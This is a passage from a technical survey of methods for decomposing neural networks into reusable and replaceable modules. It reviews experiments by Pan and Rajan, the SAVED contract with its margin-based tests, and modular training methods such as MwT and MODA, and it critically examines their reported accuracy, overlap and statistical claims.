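Pan and Rajan trained 16 networks, with one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons each, on four sets of small images with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), EMNIST (letters, of which they used A to J), FMNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (Japanese characters). After recombination, the modules were at least as accurate as the original network in nine of the 16 cases, and accuracy fell by 0.01 points on average. Without one EMNIST network, whose accuracy rose by 3.45 points, the average fall is 0.24 points.

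The modules were large, however. In the nine networks that lost no accuracy, an average of 33.79% of a module's weights were zero, so a module for one class out of ten still used about two thirds of the network. Pan and Rajan also measured the overlap between modules of the same network with the Jaccard index, which divides what two modules have in common by everything that appears in either, giving 0 for modules with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. The averages ranged from 0.40 to 0.75.

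Results from the failed variant, in which the other digits came first, suggest that the overlap keeps the modules accurate. In 14 of the 16 networks, the modules had an overlap of at most 0.14, and none of these sets exceeded 24% accuracy. In the other two, the overlap was 0.45 and 0.54, and accuracy was 96.27% and 83.84%.

### Reuse and replacement

To test reuse, Pan and Rajan combined modules from the four-layer networks in pairs. For the digits 0 and 1, for example, they ran the two modules side by side and compared their accuracy with that of a new network trained only on zeros and ones. Each dataset has ten classes, which give 45 such pairs.

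| Dataset | Median change (points) | Mean change (points) | Pairs at least as accurate as the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.30 | +0.40 | 36 of 45 |
| FMNIST | +0.00 | −0.62 | 31 of 45 |
| EMNIST | +0.62 | +0.60 | 36 of 45 |
| KMNIST | +0.05 | −0.26 | 23 of 45 |

Pan and Rajan quote the medians in their introduction and conclude that reused modules are at least as good as networks trained from scratch. The means, calculated from their table of individual pairs, support this only for MNIST and EMNIST. On FMNIST, the mean is negative because of one pair. The modules for T-shirts and shirts together reached 52.4%, barely better than guessing, while the network trained from scratch reached 84.7%. An engineer would probably want to tell these two classes apart more than any others, since almost any method can separate a shirt from a boot.

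The experiment also doesn't compare the modules with an easy alternative. Someone who has a digit recogniser and needs only 0 and 1 can keep the whole network and ignore its other eight outputs.

Combining modules from different networks is harder because, for example, nobody trained the module for the digit 1 to reject the letter I. That pair was 57.0% accurate, compared with 96.3% for a new network. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.36 points over 100 pairs of a digit and a letter, and by 8.28 points over 100 pairs of a digit and a Japanese character. Pan and Rajan also combined all ten digit modules with those for A and B to build the base-twelve recogniser that motivated the work. It was 83.40% accurate, compared with 91.45% for a network trained on the twelve classes.

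Similar shapes may not explain the whole loss. For 16 of the 20 combinations of a digit with another dataset, the worst partner was the class at the same position in its own list. For example, the worst partner for 3, the fourth digit, was D, the fourth letter (54.8%). These positions are arbitrary, so part of the loss may come from how the researchers combined or scored the modules rather than from the modules themselves.

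The replacement experiment most similar to the introduction's example of a faulty 5 succeeded. Pan and Rajan trained a network on 6,000 examples of each digit except 5, for which they used only 500. When they replaced its module for 5 with one from a properly trained network, accuracy rose from 96.82% to 98.66%. But this is a single case with an artificial fault. In a broader test, they replaced each module of four networks with one hidden layer, one at a time, with the corresponding module from a network with four hidden layers. Only 10 of the 40 replacements improved accuracy, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.76 percentage points.

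One possible reason is that nothing ensures the modules' probabilities are comparable. When several modules accept an input, the outcome depends on these probabilities, but 0.9 from one network may not mean the same as 0.9 from another. A programmer would write the requirement that they be comparable into the module's contract.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer computes each of its outputs from a small window of the image and uses the same weights, called a filter, for every window. Deleting a weight because one output was off would therefore change the outputs at every other position too. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2021) leaves the filters intact and gives each module a list of output positions to hold at zero. The paper also relaxes the first step, so that a position goes on the list only if it is off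 for every example of the class.

The procedure can then work backwards from the output and remove neurons that matter only to other classes. This is simple in ordinary layers but not in convolutional ones, where each input position belongs to several overlapping windows. The procedure can drop a position only if every output that depends on it is already marked for removal.

Pan and Rajan tested nine ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, three collections of photographs. They preferred a version of their method that works backwards only as far as the last convolutional layer. It lowered accuracy by an average of 1.77 percentage points, and its modules had an average overlap of 0.63 with the original network. For one ImageNet network with an original accuracy of 31.8%, a simpler version produced modules with an overlap of 0.33 and a combined accuracy of 21.0%.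 The preferred version raised the overlap to 0.72 and the accuracy to 31.5%, so it mostly recovered the lost accuracy by making the modules more like the original.

The results for reuse resemble those for the simpler networks. Pairs of modules from the same network were on average 2.5 points more accurate than newly trained networks, though the average covers only six pairs per dataset. Pairs that combined CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 were 12.06 points less accurate. Adjusting each module using examples of its partner's class reduced this gap to 7.63 points.

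They also estimate that reusing and replacing modules causes about 37 times less carbon emissions than training from scratch. This estimate leaves out the decomposition, which has to be done once for each network. Decomposition caused 3,800 pounds of emissions for the ImageNet models and 116 pounds for CIFAR-10.

Pan and Rajan's motivating case is a photo app that labelled a Black woman as a gorilla, after which Google suppressed the label. They trained a network on 202 classes, including people and gorillas, and replaced its gorilla module with one from a better network. Accuracy over all 202 classes rose from 26.0% to 27.2%, but this doesn't show whether the network still mistakes people for gorillas, the fault that needed repair.

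### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. In *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022), Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues tried two ways of handling this on 60 networks. In the "rolled" version, a module has one set of weights, and the procedure pools each neuron's activations from all the steps. In the "unrolled" version, a module has a separate copy of the weights for each step, and the procedure decides separately for each copy which neurons to delete.

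For networks with a single output per sequence, both versions worked, with average losses of 0.7 and 0.2 points. For networks that classify at several steps, the rolled version, which shares weights across steps, lost an average of 50.87 points, while the unrolled version, which has a separate copy for each step, lost 1.02. When the task was to label every word in a sentence by part of speech, the smallest LSTM lost 77 points with the rolled version and 0.5 with the unrolled one.

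The successful version therefore loses the original's useful property of applying the same weights at every position. Its module for nouns has different weights for the second word and the third, although a noun is a noun wherever it occurs in a sentence. The decomposition itself creates these duplicates, whereas the ones that Csordás and colleagues found arose in training.

Most recurrent networks also use tanh or a similar function, so their neurons almost never output exactly zero. Imtiaz and colleagues instead compare the average size of a neuron's activation on examples of the class and on other examples. They delete the neurons that respond less to the class, starting with the largest differences, but stop at 20% because accuracy falls beyond that. The resulting modules have an average overlap of 0.82 or 0.83 with the original network. Imtiaz and colleagues call this a significant difference,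 but the 20% limit would produce roughly the same overlap whichever neurons they deleted.

They also divided translation networks into one module per target language and then added Ukrainian to a network that translated English into French, German and Italian. They measured quality by BLEU, which scores a translation by its similarity to reference translations. A network retrained on all four languages scored 32.12, and the original modules plus a Ukrainian module from another multilingual network scored 31.94. Replacing that Ukrainian module with a small network trained only on Ukrainian raised the score to 32.53, but this only shows that two translators can run side by side, which doesn't require the original network to have separable parts.

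### Groups of layers and learned masks

*DeepArc* (Ren and Lin, 2023) divides a network not by class but into groups of consecutive layers that represent the input in similar ways. The groups share no layers, so overlap is not a problem. But every input passes through every group, so an engineer can't remove the network's ability to recognize the digit 5 by removing a group. Like Parnas's first division of his text program, this division follows the order of processing. It still makes some changes more local. Ren and Lin report that retraining fewer than 20% of the neurons is enough to repair underperforming models or adapt them to deliberately misleading inputs, with similar accuracy and 32.85% faster training.

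Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, keep the division by class but no longer infer a weight's relevance from which neurons are on. They search for a mask, as Csordás and colleagues did, by minimising

```
O = L_ce + α · L_wr
```

where L_ce is a measure of prediction error on the target problem, L_wr is the share of weights that the mask keeps, and α, usually 1, sets the balance between them. The search starts with every weight in place. Each weight has an adjustable relevance score, and the mask keeps the weights whose score is above zero. Qi and colleagues also attach a new output layer and train it along with the mask.

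This gives much smaller modules, which on average kept 10.11% of the weights and were 5.85 points more accurate than the original network on the target problem. In VGG16, an image network with 15.25 million weights, a module for recognising one CIFAR-10 class had 0.62 million on average. Qi and colleagues also examined the modules that Pan and Rajan had published for two ResNets. Those modules had lost only 18.59% of their neurons and none of their filter weights, and were 7.25 points less accurate than the original networks. The small modules also run faster and have fewer of the original network's weaknesses to misleading inputs.

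But a module's small size and high accuracy don't prove that its logic was already in the original network. On groups of five related CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy rose from 68.29% for the original network to 82.76% for the modules. Choosing between five classes may be easier than choosing between 100, but the search also fits the mask and the new output layer to the target data, so some of the module's logic may be new. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), which builds modularity in during training, measures the accuracy of recombined modules without retraining them, on the grounds that retraining would conceal their actual quality.

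The small modules probably share weights. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a module for one class needed about 30,000 weights, and a module for five related classes needed about 40,000. Qi and colleagues suggest that different classes depend on the same features, so a module often already contains the weights needed for an additional class.

| Method | What a module is | Average change in accuracy (points) | What the modules keep or share |
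|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Rajan, ordinary layers | A reduced copy of the network for one class | −0.01 | Overlap with each other of 0.40–0.75 |
| Pan and Rajan, convolutional layers | All filters, plus positions held at zero | −1.77 | Overlap with the original of 0.63 |
| Imtiaz and colleagues, unrolled | A reduced copy for each time step | −0.74 | Overlap with the original of 0.83 |
| Ren and Lin | A group of consecutive layers | Similar after partial retraining | No layers in common |
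| Qi and colleagues | A few weights and a new output layer | +5.85 | 10% of the original weights |

### Transformers

A language model has no short list of classes to divide it by, so recent work on transformers uses other units. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) treats trained layers as modules, saving them as separate files and inserting them into compatible models without needing the original training data. It compares this method with LoRA, a common way to adapt a model by training small additional matrices, on three models with 124 million to 20 billion parameters. According to the paper, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was between about a third and a fortieth of LoRA's, and training was 2 to 28 times faster. These results concern how well layers carry knowledge of a subject into another model, and a transplanted layer may still perform many functions at once.

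*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to dividing a transformer by function. It finds the pieces of the weight matrices that the four-layer language model of Bushnaq and colleagues uses on a few chosen inputs. The inputs were the Python prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model correctly completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 77 pieces for the two prompts together. When the researchers repeated the search on each prompt alone, 18 of these pieces matched only the results for the first prompt, 19 matched only the results for the second, and 32 appeared to serve both. A stand-alone module for "np" would therefore need about 50 pieces, and almost two thirds of them would also be needed in the module for "pd".

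## Testing whether a decomposition keeps the network's behaviour

Ten complete copies of a digit recogniser can pass as ten modules if accuracy is the only test. Lee and colleagues propose a stricter test, which requires the modules together to make the same predictions as the original network on inputs where its predictions are easiest to change. Each module must also be smaller than the network and different from the other modules.

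### Why the test uses inputs near the decision boundary

Accuracy can stay the same while many predictions change, because new errors can balance old errors that have disappeared. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these changes "flips" when they studied compressed language models, such as those that store each weight with fewer bits. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those. Singh also compared two ways of compressing one model on 1,000 maths problems. The two versions scored 74.28% and 73.70%, but only one of them was right on 17.66% of the problems.

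Decomposition also removes parts of a network, so Lee and colleagues compare predictions input by input. They concentrate on inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change to the network is most likely to alter the predicted class. They find these inputs using the logit margin, the difference between the two highest output scores. In the four-neuron network from the first section, the margin is 2 for (1, −1), 0.4 for (1, 1) and 0.18 for (1, 0.3). Deleting the weight from N11 to N22 changed the predicted class only for (1, 0.3), which has the smallest margin.

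Experiments on compression support this choice. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compares decisions that changed with decisions that stayed the same when a model was made smaller. When one decision of each kind was picked at random, the changed one had the smaller margin in the original model 72% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of compression.

### The contract

Lee and colleagues write S for the set of units (neurons or channels) in the original network and S_k for the units that module k keeps. A decomposition satisfies their contract if it meets three conditions:

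```
disagreement:  share of low-margin inputs whose predicted class changes  ≤  ε
overlap:       |S_i ∩ S_j| / |S_i ∪ S_j|  ≤  γ     for every pair of modules
size:          |S_k| / |S|  ≤  1 − η               for every module
```

The overlap is the Jaccard index from the previous section. In the experiments, ε is 0.1, γ is 0.5 and η is 0.3, and the low-margin inputs are the 20% with the smallest margins. The modules may therefore change the prediction for up to 10% of these inputs, and each module must leave out at least 30% of the units.

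This contract allows some failures and counts only low-margin inputs, which lie near the decision boundary, whereas a postcondition in Meyer's contracts must hold on every call. Lee and colleagues prove that total disagreement is at most ε plus the share of all inputs that lie further from the boundary and still change class. The contract doesn't limit that share, so someone has to measure it separately.

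### How SAVED builds and tests the modules

SAVED (Semantic-Aware Verification-Driven Decomposition) is the procedure that Lee and colleagues use to look for a decomposition that meets the contract. It has four phases:

1. Make one copy of the network for each class. Each copy outputs two numbers, the score for its own class and the highest score among the other classes. The combined prediction is the class whose module gives its own class the highest score. At this stage, the predictions are exactly those of the original network.
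2. Find inputs near the boundary. The procedure changes an input in small steps, each chosen to weaken the current prediction, until the class changes. The result may lie well beyond the boundary, so the procedure then tests the midpoint between the old and new inputs, keeps the half of the line whose ends have different classes, and repeats.
3. Learn a mask for each module. The mask decides which units to keep, while the weights stay frozen. Its training data combine the original inputs with those from the boundary search.
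4. Check the contract. The procedure combines the modules and measures their disagreement with the original network, their overlap and their sizes.

In the four-neuron network, a boundary search can start from (1, −1), which belongs to class 1, and (1, 1), which belongs to class 2. Their midpoint, (1, 0), belongs to class 1, so the search continues between (1, 0) and (1, 1). The next midpoints are (1, 0.5), in class 1, and (1, 0.75), in class 2, and the search converges to the boundary at about (1, 0.667). The method suits images better than text, because there is no sentence halfway between two sentences. For a language model, the search presumably has to use the vectors that represent words, and the points it finds may not correspond to any text.

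Lee and colleagues' mask-learning method, LBMask, gives each unit an adjustable number that determines its probability of being kept. During training, the method rounds each probability to "keep" or "remove" when it runs the module, but adjusts the underlying numbers as though it hadn't rounded. The training objective combines prediction error with a penalty for keeping units, and the method usually aims to remove half of them. The objective as listed doesn't penalize overlap with other modules.

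The masks remove whole neurons or channels instead of individual weights. In a convolutional network, removing a channel changes the number of inputs to the next layer, so SAVED also trims the adjoining weights and matches the masks across skip connections. Each module then becomes a smaller network that can run on its own.

### One success in four settings

Lee and colleagues tested a small version of BERT, a language transformer, on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and news articles into four (AG News). They also tested two image networks, the convolutional ResNet-34 and the transformer DeiT-small, on CIFAR-10.

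| BERT task | Disagreement | Disagreement with sampling correction | Largest overlap | Units removed | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | 0.0521 | 0.0636 | 0.3629 | 50% | Satisfied |
| AG News | 0.2125 | 0.2473 | 0.3950 | 50% | Not satisfied |

Both image networks failed because disagreement was too high, although the modules were small and distinct enough. According to the abstract, language transformers nevertheless largely preserve their boundaries under decomposition. This claim is based on two tasks with the same model, and the decomposition succeeded on one of them.

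The experiments also can't show whether the architecture or the data caused the difference. DeiT is a transformer too, and the image networks performed a different task from BERT. AG News has fewer classes than DBPedia, so each module may have had to represent more with half of the units, but Lee and colleagues caution that the two tasks also differ in vocabulary and subject matter.

The definition of a low margin may have made DBPedia easier. The test always selects the 20% of inputs with the lowest margins, however large those margins are. If BERT is confident about nearly every DBPedia entry, many of the selected inputs may still have large margins. The share of inputs with small margins can vary greatly between datasets. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, 4% of items in one group of tests had a margin below one, compared with 59% in another.

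On DBPedia, Lee and colleagues compared LBMask with two pruning methods, which remove parts of a network to make it smaller. Wanda selects weights by their size and their input activations, and MI pruning selects units by how much information their activations carry about the correct class.

| Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LBMask, all units start equal | 0.0521 | 0.3629 |
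| LBMask, units with larger weights start ahead | 0.1272 | 0.9223 |
| Wanda, individual weights | 0.0097 | 0.9940 |
| Wanda, whole units | 0.3795 | 0.9885 |
| MI pruning, whole units | 0.3491 | 0.8668 |

Wanda kept the original predictions best when it removed individual weights, but its 14 modules were almost identical, in effect copies of one smaller network. Only the limit on overlap between modules rules out such copies.

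Even in the successful decomposition, at least one of the 14 modules is unreliable on its own. Lee and colleagues also measured disagreement for each module separately. It was 0.0165 for the best DBPedia module, 0.0675 for a typical one and 0.5072 for the worst. The combined prediction was still accurate because scores from other modules could compensate. An engineer who reused the worst module in another program would not have those scores to correct its errors.

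For the image networks, Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off at every pruning level they tried. Masks that removed individual weights could restore some of the predictions, but only when the modules were nearly identical. They conclude that image networks spread the logic for each class across shared features. However, Csordás and colleagues found weights exclusive to single classes in networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. The results may be compatible, because a channel can contain exclusive weights for several classes, and LBMask can only keep or remove whole channels. The logic might also separate in subspaces, as it did in the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues.

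### Overlap between random halves

An overlap of 0.3629 is only slightly higher than the overlap expected between two randomly chosen halves of a network. Each unit has a probability of 0.25 of being in both halves and 0.75 of being in at least one, so the expected overlap is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. Lee and colleagues don't report this baseline. If each module keeps half of the units, the most similar pair of DBPedia modules shared about 53% of their units, compared with 50% by chance. The limit of 0.5 would allow them to share two thirds.

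The overlap could not have been much lower either, according to a calculation that the paper also omits. If 14 modules each keep half of the units, each unit belongs to seven modules on average. The average overlap is lowest when every unit belongs to exactly seven. Then 21 of the 91 possible pairs of modules share each unit, so two modules have on average 3/13 of all units in common, an overlap of 0.30. At 50% pruning, the most similar pair must therefore overlap by at least 0.30, while random halves overlap by about 0.33. Such a small difference gives little evidence about whether each class has its own logic.

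Mask training evidently found better halves of the network than Wanda and MI pruning, which also kept half but had disagreements of 0.3795 and 0.3491 when they removed whole units, so the modules were not random. But if a network has many redundant neurons, it may have many halves that work well, and separate training runs may find different ones regardless of the class. Researchers could test this by training two masks for the same class with different random seeds. If those masks also overlap by about 0.36, the differences between modules don't show class-specific logic.

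Csordás and colleagues relied on removing the selected weights rather than drawing conclusions from shared weights alone, because nobody knew how much sharing to expect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses both a removal test and a random baseline to test 75 circuits (parts of a network that perform a particular task) in language models. Each circuit outperformed all 100 random parts with the same number of connections. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. Lee and colleagues report neither test for their modules.

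Mask training may also create a function that the network didn't have. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that networks with random, untrained weights reached 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10 through masking alone. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports masks on random weights that matched the performance of a trained, unmasked network. LBMask has less freedom because it selects whole units, but its success still doesn't prove that each class already had a module. Lee and colleagues published their code and saved models, so other researchers could run controls for this.

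### Sampling error and distance from the boundary

Lee and colleagues measured disagreement on a sample, so they add a correction before comparing it with the limit of 0.1. The correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent measurements is likely to be from the true average:

```
h = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )
```

Here δ, set to 0.05, is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The theorem uses |S|, the size of the whole sample, for n, although the measured average includes only the low-margin inputs. (S here is the sample of inputs, not the network's units.) The reported corrections are 0.0115 for DBPedia and 0.0348 for AG News. Solving the formula for n gives about 14,000 and 1,520 inputs, a fifth of the standard test sets of 70,000 and 7,600 examples. The experiments therefore appear to use the number of low-margin inputs, which is correct,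 and the mistake is in the printed theorem. Using the whole test sets would have reduced the corrections to about 0.005 and 0.016, without changing either result.

A more serious problem is that the inequality requires the modules to be fixed before the test inputs are drawn, but the printed algorithm uses the same dataset S to train the masks and to measure disagreement. If the experiments did the same, the masks could have fitted the test inputs, and the inequality would not apply.

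Even with separate data, the bound covers only sampling error. It can show that disagreement on all low-margin inputs is probably close to disagreement on the sampled ones. But the theorem is meant to bound disagreement on inputs within a certain distance of the boundary. More samples would not make the bound apply to those inputs, because a small margin doesn't guarantee a small distance. In the four-neuron network, the input (1, 0.5) has a margin of zero but lies 0.14 from the boundary. The input (1, 0.7) has a larger margin, 0.04, but lies only 0.03 away.

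*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) reports how closely margin and distance agree in image networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs. The researchers estimated each distance by searching for the smallest change that altered the class. The rank correlation, which is 1 if margin and distance put the images in the same order, ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and all but two networks scored at least 0.68. In the network with the lowest correlation, a margin threshold that caught 95% of the images vulnerable to a slight change also flagged 83% of the others. Lee and colleagues do not mention training their networks this way, and Ngnawé and colleagues note that distances may mean little in fragile networks, where every image lies close to the boundary.

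Formal verification can replace testing on a sample with a proof for a whole region of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and one of its circuits into a larger network that gives both the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for all inputs within a certain distance of selected ones. In their experiments on image networks, circuits tested only on samples could stop agreeing with the network after even infinitesimal changes to an input. Their proofs rule this out, but only near the selected inputs. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) compare a pruned network with its original and aim to cover larger parts of the input space. They use a condition based on confidence, which could complement a test of low-margin inputs.

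### The claimed benefit for verification

Lee and colleagues state in their introduction that decomposition "significantly improves the scalability of neural network analysis" because verification programs can work on smaller modules. Their experiments test whether a decomposition can satisfy the contract, whether it needs limits on both disagreement and overlap, and how the results vary between architectures. They don't report running a verification program on the modules, so the experiments don't measure the improvement in scalability. They leave the use of modules in verification to future work and call it a key next step.

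The idea is plausible, since *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) also proposes pruning to make proofs easier. But it reports that exact verification tools mostly failed to finish within ten minutes of processor time on unpruned networks with about 50,000 connections and 896 neurons, and half of even a small BERT is far larger. The total work could also increase. A proof about one module's score involves half of the original units, but a proof about the predicted class has to compare the scores of all 14 modules, which together contain seven times as many units as the original network.

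## Training networks so that their logic forms modules

A developer who trains her own network can make separability an aim of training instead of searching a finished network for separable parts. She must decide what to separate and in which layers, what to leave shared, and how to send each input to the right module. The evidence on localisation offers some guidance. Functions with little in common separate most easily, and Csordás and colleagues suggested that ordinary networks lack a separate mechanism for sending data to a routine.

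### Experts fixed in the architecture

A mixture of experts replaces a layer with several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses one or a few of them for each input. Designers of large models use it mainly to save computation, since the model can have many more weights than it uses on any one input. An engineer can see which weights belong to which expert. But Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, point out that separate experts don't necessarily have meaningful functions. For example, several may learn the same thing.

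Designers can also fix the routing in advance, though an expert that receives only one kind of input may not hold all the logic for it. A design called DEMix gives each domain of text its own expert in every layer. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tested whether deleting such an expert removes what a model has learned about its domain. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with one expert for stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands and another for the rest. When they labelled every forest story, deleting the forest expert made the model worse at forest stories. When they left some forest stories unlabelled, deleting the expert made the model better at forest stories. The other expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories and many more stories without forests, so it predicted forest stories better than the forest expert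 did.

### Cohesion and coupling as training losses

Software engineers judge a division into modules by cohesion (how closely related the code within a module is) and coupling (how much the modules depend on one another). *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) turned both into losses for convolutional classifiers. In its method, MwT, cohesion is high when images of the same class use the same filters, and coupling is low when different classes use different filters.

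MwT adds a mask generator to each convolutional layer. This small extra layer takes the same input and outputs a mask, which contains one number between 0 and 1 for each filter. The network multiplies each filter's output by its number, so a zero switches the filter off for that image. MwT compares masks by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two masks are proportional and 0 if no filter is on in both. It doesn't compare sets of filters because training needs quantities that change gradually, and a filter is either in a set or not.

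```
L_ch = 1 − average of cos(mask, mask') over pairs of images of the same class
L_cp =     average of cos(mask, mask') over pairs of images of different classes
O    = L_ce + α · L_ch + β · L_cp
```

L_ce is the usual classification error. The averages give every class, or every pair of classes, the same weight. Qi and colleagues chose α between 0.5 and 1.3 and β between 1.5 and 3.5, depending on the network and dataset. After training, MwT puts a filter in the module for a class if the filter was on for more than 90% of that class's training images. It then deletes the mask generators, which are no longer needed.

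An ordinary network already has high cohesion, because it uses most of its filters for every image. The cohesion loss helps keep cohesion high while training reduces coupling. When Qi and colleagues left this loss out, cohesion fell quickly along with coupling. Images of the same class then used different filters, and the module grew because it had to include all of them.

The tests of MwT used VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Average accuracy fell from 94.34% to 93.29%. On average, a module kept 20.5% of the filters, and the overlap between modules (the Jaccard index) was 0.24. On two other networks, training took 107 minutes instead of 53, but dividing the trained network took 18 seconds. CNNSplitter, which searches a finished network for the relevant filters, took almost three hours to do the division and kept 56.8% of the filters,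 compared with 14.6% for MwT.

These percentages leave out the fully connected layers, which MwT doesn't divide and which hold more than half of VGG16's weights on CIFAR-10. The 93.29% accuracy is for the network before it was divided. To reuse modules, Qi and colleagues merge the filters for the chosen classes, add a new output layer and train the result for a few more rounds. Merged modules for pairs of classes then needed 34% of the filters and were as accurate as the ordinary network. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* reports that without the extra training, merged modules from VGG16 averaged 47.9% accuracy on subsets of the CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network. One likely reason is that deleting the mask generators also removes the numbers that scaled each filter's output during training.

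### Shaping the activations directly

The same paper proposes MODA, which applies similar losses to the activations themselves. It needs no mask generators and can also divide fully connected layers.

```
L_aff = 1 − average of cos(y, y') over pairs of images of the same class
L_dis =     average of cos(y, y') over pairs of images of different classes
L_com =     average sum of the activations in y
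L     = L_ce + α · L_aff + β · L_dis + γ · L_com
```

Here y is the list of activations in a layer, and the researchers average each loss over the layers. In a convolutional layer, they first average each channel over all positions. The affinity loss L_aff corresponds to cohesion and the dispersion loss L_dis to coupling. The compactness loss L_com pushes weak activations to exactly zero. By default, α and β are 1 and γ is 0.3.

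The three-class network used earlier to illustrate Pan and Rajan's method shows how the losses interact. In its hidden layer of four neurons, class A turns on H1 and H2, class B turns on H2 and H3, and class C turns on H3 and H4, always with the value 1. Suppose a training batch contains two images of each class, and training gradually turns H2 off for class B.

| H2 on images of class B | L_aff | L_dis | L_com | Weighted sum |
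|---|---|---|---|---|
| On for both | 0 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.933 |
| Off for one | 0.098 | 0.285 | 1.833 | 0.932 |
| Off for both | 0 | 0.236 | 1.667 | 0.736 |

In the first row, A and B share one of their two active neurons, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. B and C also share one, and A and C share none, so the average similarity is 0.333. Turning H2 off for only one of the two class B images hardly lowers the sum, because the two images then differ and the affinity loss rises. Turning it off for both lowers the sum considerably.

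The network still classifies B correctly, with scores of 0, 2 and 1 for A, B and C instead of 1, 3 and 1. But B's lead has fallen from 2 to 1, so L_ce penalizes the change, and whether training makes it depends on the weights of the losses. The modules for A and B no longer overlap. The module for B now consists only of H3, which also belongs to the module for C, so the similarity between B and C has risen from 0.5 to 0.71.

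MODA puts a neuron in a class's module if it is active on at least 90% of that class's training images. A neuron that meets this threshold for several classes goes into each of their modules. An engineer can build a network for a few of the classes by merging their modules layer by layer, without further training. The next table compares the methods for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with module sizes and overlaps given as shares of the network's weights.

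| Training method | Accuracy before division | Module size | Overlap of two modules | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | – | – | 0.81 hours |
| MwT | 90.55% | 52.2% | 50.5% | 1.38 hours |
| MODA | 91.86% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.13 hours |

Merged MODA modules averaged 94.5% accuracy on subsets of the classes, close to the ordinary network's 95.2%. Over 15 combinations of network and dataset, MODA's average accuracy before division was 83.7%, compared with 83.9% for ordinary training and 63.0% for MwT. MODA took 33% longer than ordinary training, and MwT took 79% longer. The comparison may be unfair to MwT, because the researchers ran it with its default settings on networks and datasets for which Qi and colleagues had not tuned it.

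MODA's results on ImageNet are weaker. The researchers used two sets of 100 classes, one chosen at random and one made up of dog breeds. Dividing the reported overlap by the reported module size gives the fraction of a module's weights that also appear in a typical other module.

| Network and images | Accuracy, ordinary → MODA | Module size | Share also in a second module |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.62% → 91.86% | 2.7% | 52% |
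| VGG16, random classes | 85.11% → 85.63% | 8.8% | 88% |
| VGG16, dog breeds | 80.31% → 80.45% | 7.9% | 94% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.37% → 90.94% | 8.1% | 68% |
| ResNet18, random classes | 85.57% → 85.25% | 98.2% | 99% |
| ResNet18, dog breeds | 78.15% → 78.49% | 99.1% | 100% |

ResNet18's ImageNet modules are almost complete copies of the network. VGG16's 100 dog-breed modules are small but nearly identical, so training has removed unnecessary weights without dividing the rest by breed. ResNet18's accuracy fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, where its modules separated to some extent, and hardly changed on ImageNet, where they didn't. The average loss of 0.2 points therefore probably understates how much accuracy networks lose when their modules separate.

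Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) object in *CORTEX* that MwT and MODA penalise similarity between every pair of classes and so may discourage useful sharing. In practice, MODA's modules still share a lot in the early layers. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, two modules share over 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in each of the last three. This fits the usual view that early layers detect edges and textures, which every class needs. But some classes, such as dog breeds, have much more than edges in common, so class labels may be the wrong way to divide a network into modules.

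MODA also addresses a problem that Pan and Rajan met when they replaced modules: scores from different networks aren't comparable. MODA replaces a weak network's score for a class with the score from a better module, then trains one small calibration layer to adjust all the scores. Accuracy on the replaced class rose by an average of 10.1 points in networks that had overfitted their training data and 14.0 points in networks with too little training. With the same modules but CNNSplitter's way of combining scores, the gains were 0.9 and 0.3 points, so the calibration layer accounts for most of the improvement.

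### Blocks that compete without class labels

Rossigneux and Haroun let training decide which classes belong together. Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules, divides a layer into K blocks of neurons. For each input, it calculates every block's energy, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. Only the block with the most energy stays on, both during training and in use. The energies E_k also determine two routing losses:

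```
q_k      = exp(E_k / τ) / sum over all blocks j of exp(E_j / τ)
L_sample = average over inputs of  −Σ q_k · ln q_k
L_bal    = Σ p_k · ln p_k          (p_k = average of q_k over the batch)
L        = L_task + α · (L_sample + L_bal)
```

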